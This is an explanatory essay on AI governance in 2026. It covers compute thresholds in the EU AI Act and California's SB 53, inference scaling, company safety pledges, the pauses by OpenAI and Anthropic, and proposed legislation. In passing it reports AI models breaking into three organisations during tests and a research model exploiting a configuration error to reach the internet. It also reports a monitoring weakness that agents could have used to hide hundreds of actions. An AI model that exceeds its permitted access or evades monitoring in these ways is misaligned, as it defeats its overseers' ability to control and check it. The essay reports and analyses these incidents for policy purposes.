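Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, although the breach happened at OpenAI. If the breach had been the main cause, OpenAI's rate would probably have been higher. Existing views about risk probably mattered more, though the organisers may also have had more contacts at Anthropic. The rates are approximate because LinkedIn gives only a rough count of employees.

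Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too mild, because its wording would also fit the views of someone worried only about the security failures of 2026. Mowshowitz agreed that it understated the danger but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

It makes practical sense to ask for such tools before anyone needs them, because most take years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check that others were keeping to limits on AI. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres at once, but most other methods need years of research. One of the more promising is a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that checks what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought a version could be designed and tested in under two years, not counting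 the time needed to fit it to existing chips. If automated research could take off within two years, as Wolfe's remark implies, the processor would barely be ready in time even if work began in July 2026.

### Compute thresholds in law

To set a compute threshold, a government has to forecast how large a model must be to be dangerous. Once the threshold is set, the government can act on a measurement instead of a forecast. A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so the law can apply before anyone has tested the model. When President Biden signed an order with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, no publicly known model had reached it.

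| Rule | Threshold | Main effect | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | The European Commission can change the number or designate models by their capabilities |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP | Required developers to report to the government | No longer in force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus a revenue test for the strictest duties | Requires developers to publish safety information | Needs an act of the state legislature |

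A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million today. After five years it would cost $14 million if performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, or $27 million at 30 percent. A rule written for a few giant companies would then also apply to many smaller ones.

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year, that threshold would rise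 tenfold about every 17 months, and a model dangerous enough to regulate one year would soon fall outside the rules.

### How capable models stay under a threshold

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a capability to a third each year, a capability that first took 10²⁷ FLOP drops below the 10²⁶ threshold after 2.1 years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the drop takes 1.3 years. So a fixed threshold can cover more and more harmless models while missing new models with a capability that worried legislators.

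A developer can also spend more on running a model rather than on training it. Ord (2025) suggested in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. That would be too expensive for everyday use, but someone who wanted help with a single weapon might need only a few answers.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this idea on benchmark results. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the GPQA Diamond performance that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. The paper calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Over three tenfold steps in training compute, a factor of 14 per step compounds to about 3,000, and 1.4 orders of magnitude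 per step compounds to about 16,000. Ord's 10,000 lies between them, so these results do not contradict his example.

Extra inference eventually stops helping, which is evidence against the example. In every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more computation scored higher at every token budget. He also compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On a scientific programming test, each extra token helped the larger model about five times as much as it helped the smaller one. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful, but the number of tokens a model can use before its scores level off has generally been growing.

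Models that stay inside a company are another gap because, as Ord points out, the extra EU duties apply only once a developer puts a model on the EU market. A company could use long runs of one model to train a better one, repeat the process, and greatly improve its best system before regulators or the public knew. Amodei later proposed that companies assess risks before internal use as well as before release, which would partly close this gap.

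As one remedy, Ord considers a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though it would make the rules more complicated. Regulators could also test capabilities directly, with a large inference budget. The EU's existing law allows a move to capability tests, but California's SB 53 does not. Such tests would miss fewer dangerous models, but developers would no longer know before training which rules applied to them.

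### Company thresholds and promises

AI companies have set their own capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards required once a model has them. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an early survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that AI companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Crossing a threshold has led to restrictions more often than to a long halt. Nolan reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at its "critical" level until it could build better controls. GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at that level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing it two days later but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company had paused some internal work on Astra in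 August and strengthened its controls, so it could argue that it had kept its promise, but OpenAI itself judged whether the controls were good enough.

Anthropic's earlier policy was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge before anyone could test it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But the new policy protects least when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

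The US government has also acted on capabilities without publishing clear thresholds. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar abilities. These interventions restricted the release of models but not their training.

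### The pauses of 2026

| When | Company | What stopped | Preceding event | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | At most 11 days |
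| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

In July, after the breach, Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and told interviewers that it had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He added that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI had known for years that such behaviour was possible, but it interrupted its work only after an actual attack.

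OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

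These pauses show that companies can stop some of their most valuable work within days. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop long enough to solve a hard problem, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again.

Anthropic's November delay came closest to early action. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei postponed pre-training (the initial, most expensive stage of training) until January to strengthen the next model's safeguards. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

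Six weeks is about half the time METR's time horizon takes to double if it doubles every 89 days, and about a fifth if it doubles every 207 days. The delay is short, and it might not slow the whole industry if other companies keep training.

The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price. The company's shares, listed since 19 November, rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. UA.News' Chinese edition, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, notes other good news that day, including a favourable broker's report, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. It also quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit AI companies because each new generation of models costs much more than the last.

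### From promises to proposed laws

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should control the pace of AI progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws had already called recent AI behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

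Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and allow the government to block training or releases. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one. UA.News reports that he preferred capability thresholds to limits on computation but left regulators to choose the levels.

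Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work at each level before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman did not explain what role government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but companies calculate this differently.

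*AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws by 2 December. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape rules to keep competitors out. Unlike large companies, makers of small specialised models cannot afford the fixed cost of audits. Exempting small models would partly answer this objection, and Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier. But without a stated threshold, start-ups and open-weight developers cannot tell whether they would be exempt.

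A voluntary agreement could also break competition law, since companies that jointly slow production may be acting as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The legal risk gives companies a reason to want legislation even if they all trust one another.

President Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Trump argued in September that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and later promised never to "stifle" the technology. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had chosen to delay a model. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejected a slowdown,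 which would reduce orders for his company's chips.

### Do short timelines cause early action?

People who prepare early for AI risks often expect powerful AI soon, but this does not show that the expectation caused them to prepare. Worry about AI may lead people to adopt short timelines or to join groups where short timelines are common. The same evidence, such as a surprisingly capable model, may also shorten someone's timeline and make them more worried.

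The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the sceptical group 30 percent. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about when AI will cause serious harm, but timing cannot fully explain the smaller gap because the second question also covered less extreme outcomes. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion.

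Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests other reasons why experts differ in how concerned they are. The experts divided into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. A person can expect powerful AI within five years and still not worry, if they think people will control it. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may seek the same things, such as resources or their own survival. The survey cannot show whether learning these ideas makes people worried or worried people are more likely to learn them.

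Following the same organisation over time gives better evidence than comparing different people. Coefficient Giving was already worried about AI in 2016, so new worry cannot easily explain why its spending rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The organisation cites shorter timelines as a major reason, and its shift towards starting new projects fits that explanation. However, this is one organisation with growing resources, and its staff may overstate how much their change in beliefs mattered.

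Incidents can change people's advice without changing their timelines. Before the Hugging Face breach, Mowshowitz favoured preparing for a slowdown but thought it premature to force one. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its problems. He already expected rapid progress, but he now had new evidence of how badly current models could behave.

Short timelines can also make people race. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", and Meta was spending heavily to build it. Someone who expects decisive technology within a few years has more reason to prepare for its dangers, but also more reason to get it before a rival does. In 2016, Karnofsky warned that racing could leave too little time for precautions. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which became one of the leading competitors. Anthropic faces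 the same conflict. Since it changed its policy in February, its willingness to pause has depended partly on how close its rivals are.

A survey experiment could test the effect of timelines more directly by giving people randomly assigned arrival dates and then asking what they would support or fund. Random assignment would spread people who were already worried roughly evenly across the dates. The results would apply more to voters than to company leaders, whose decisions also depend on what they expect their competitors to do.
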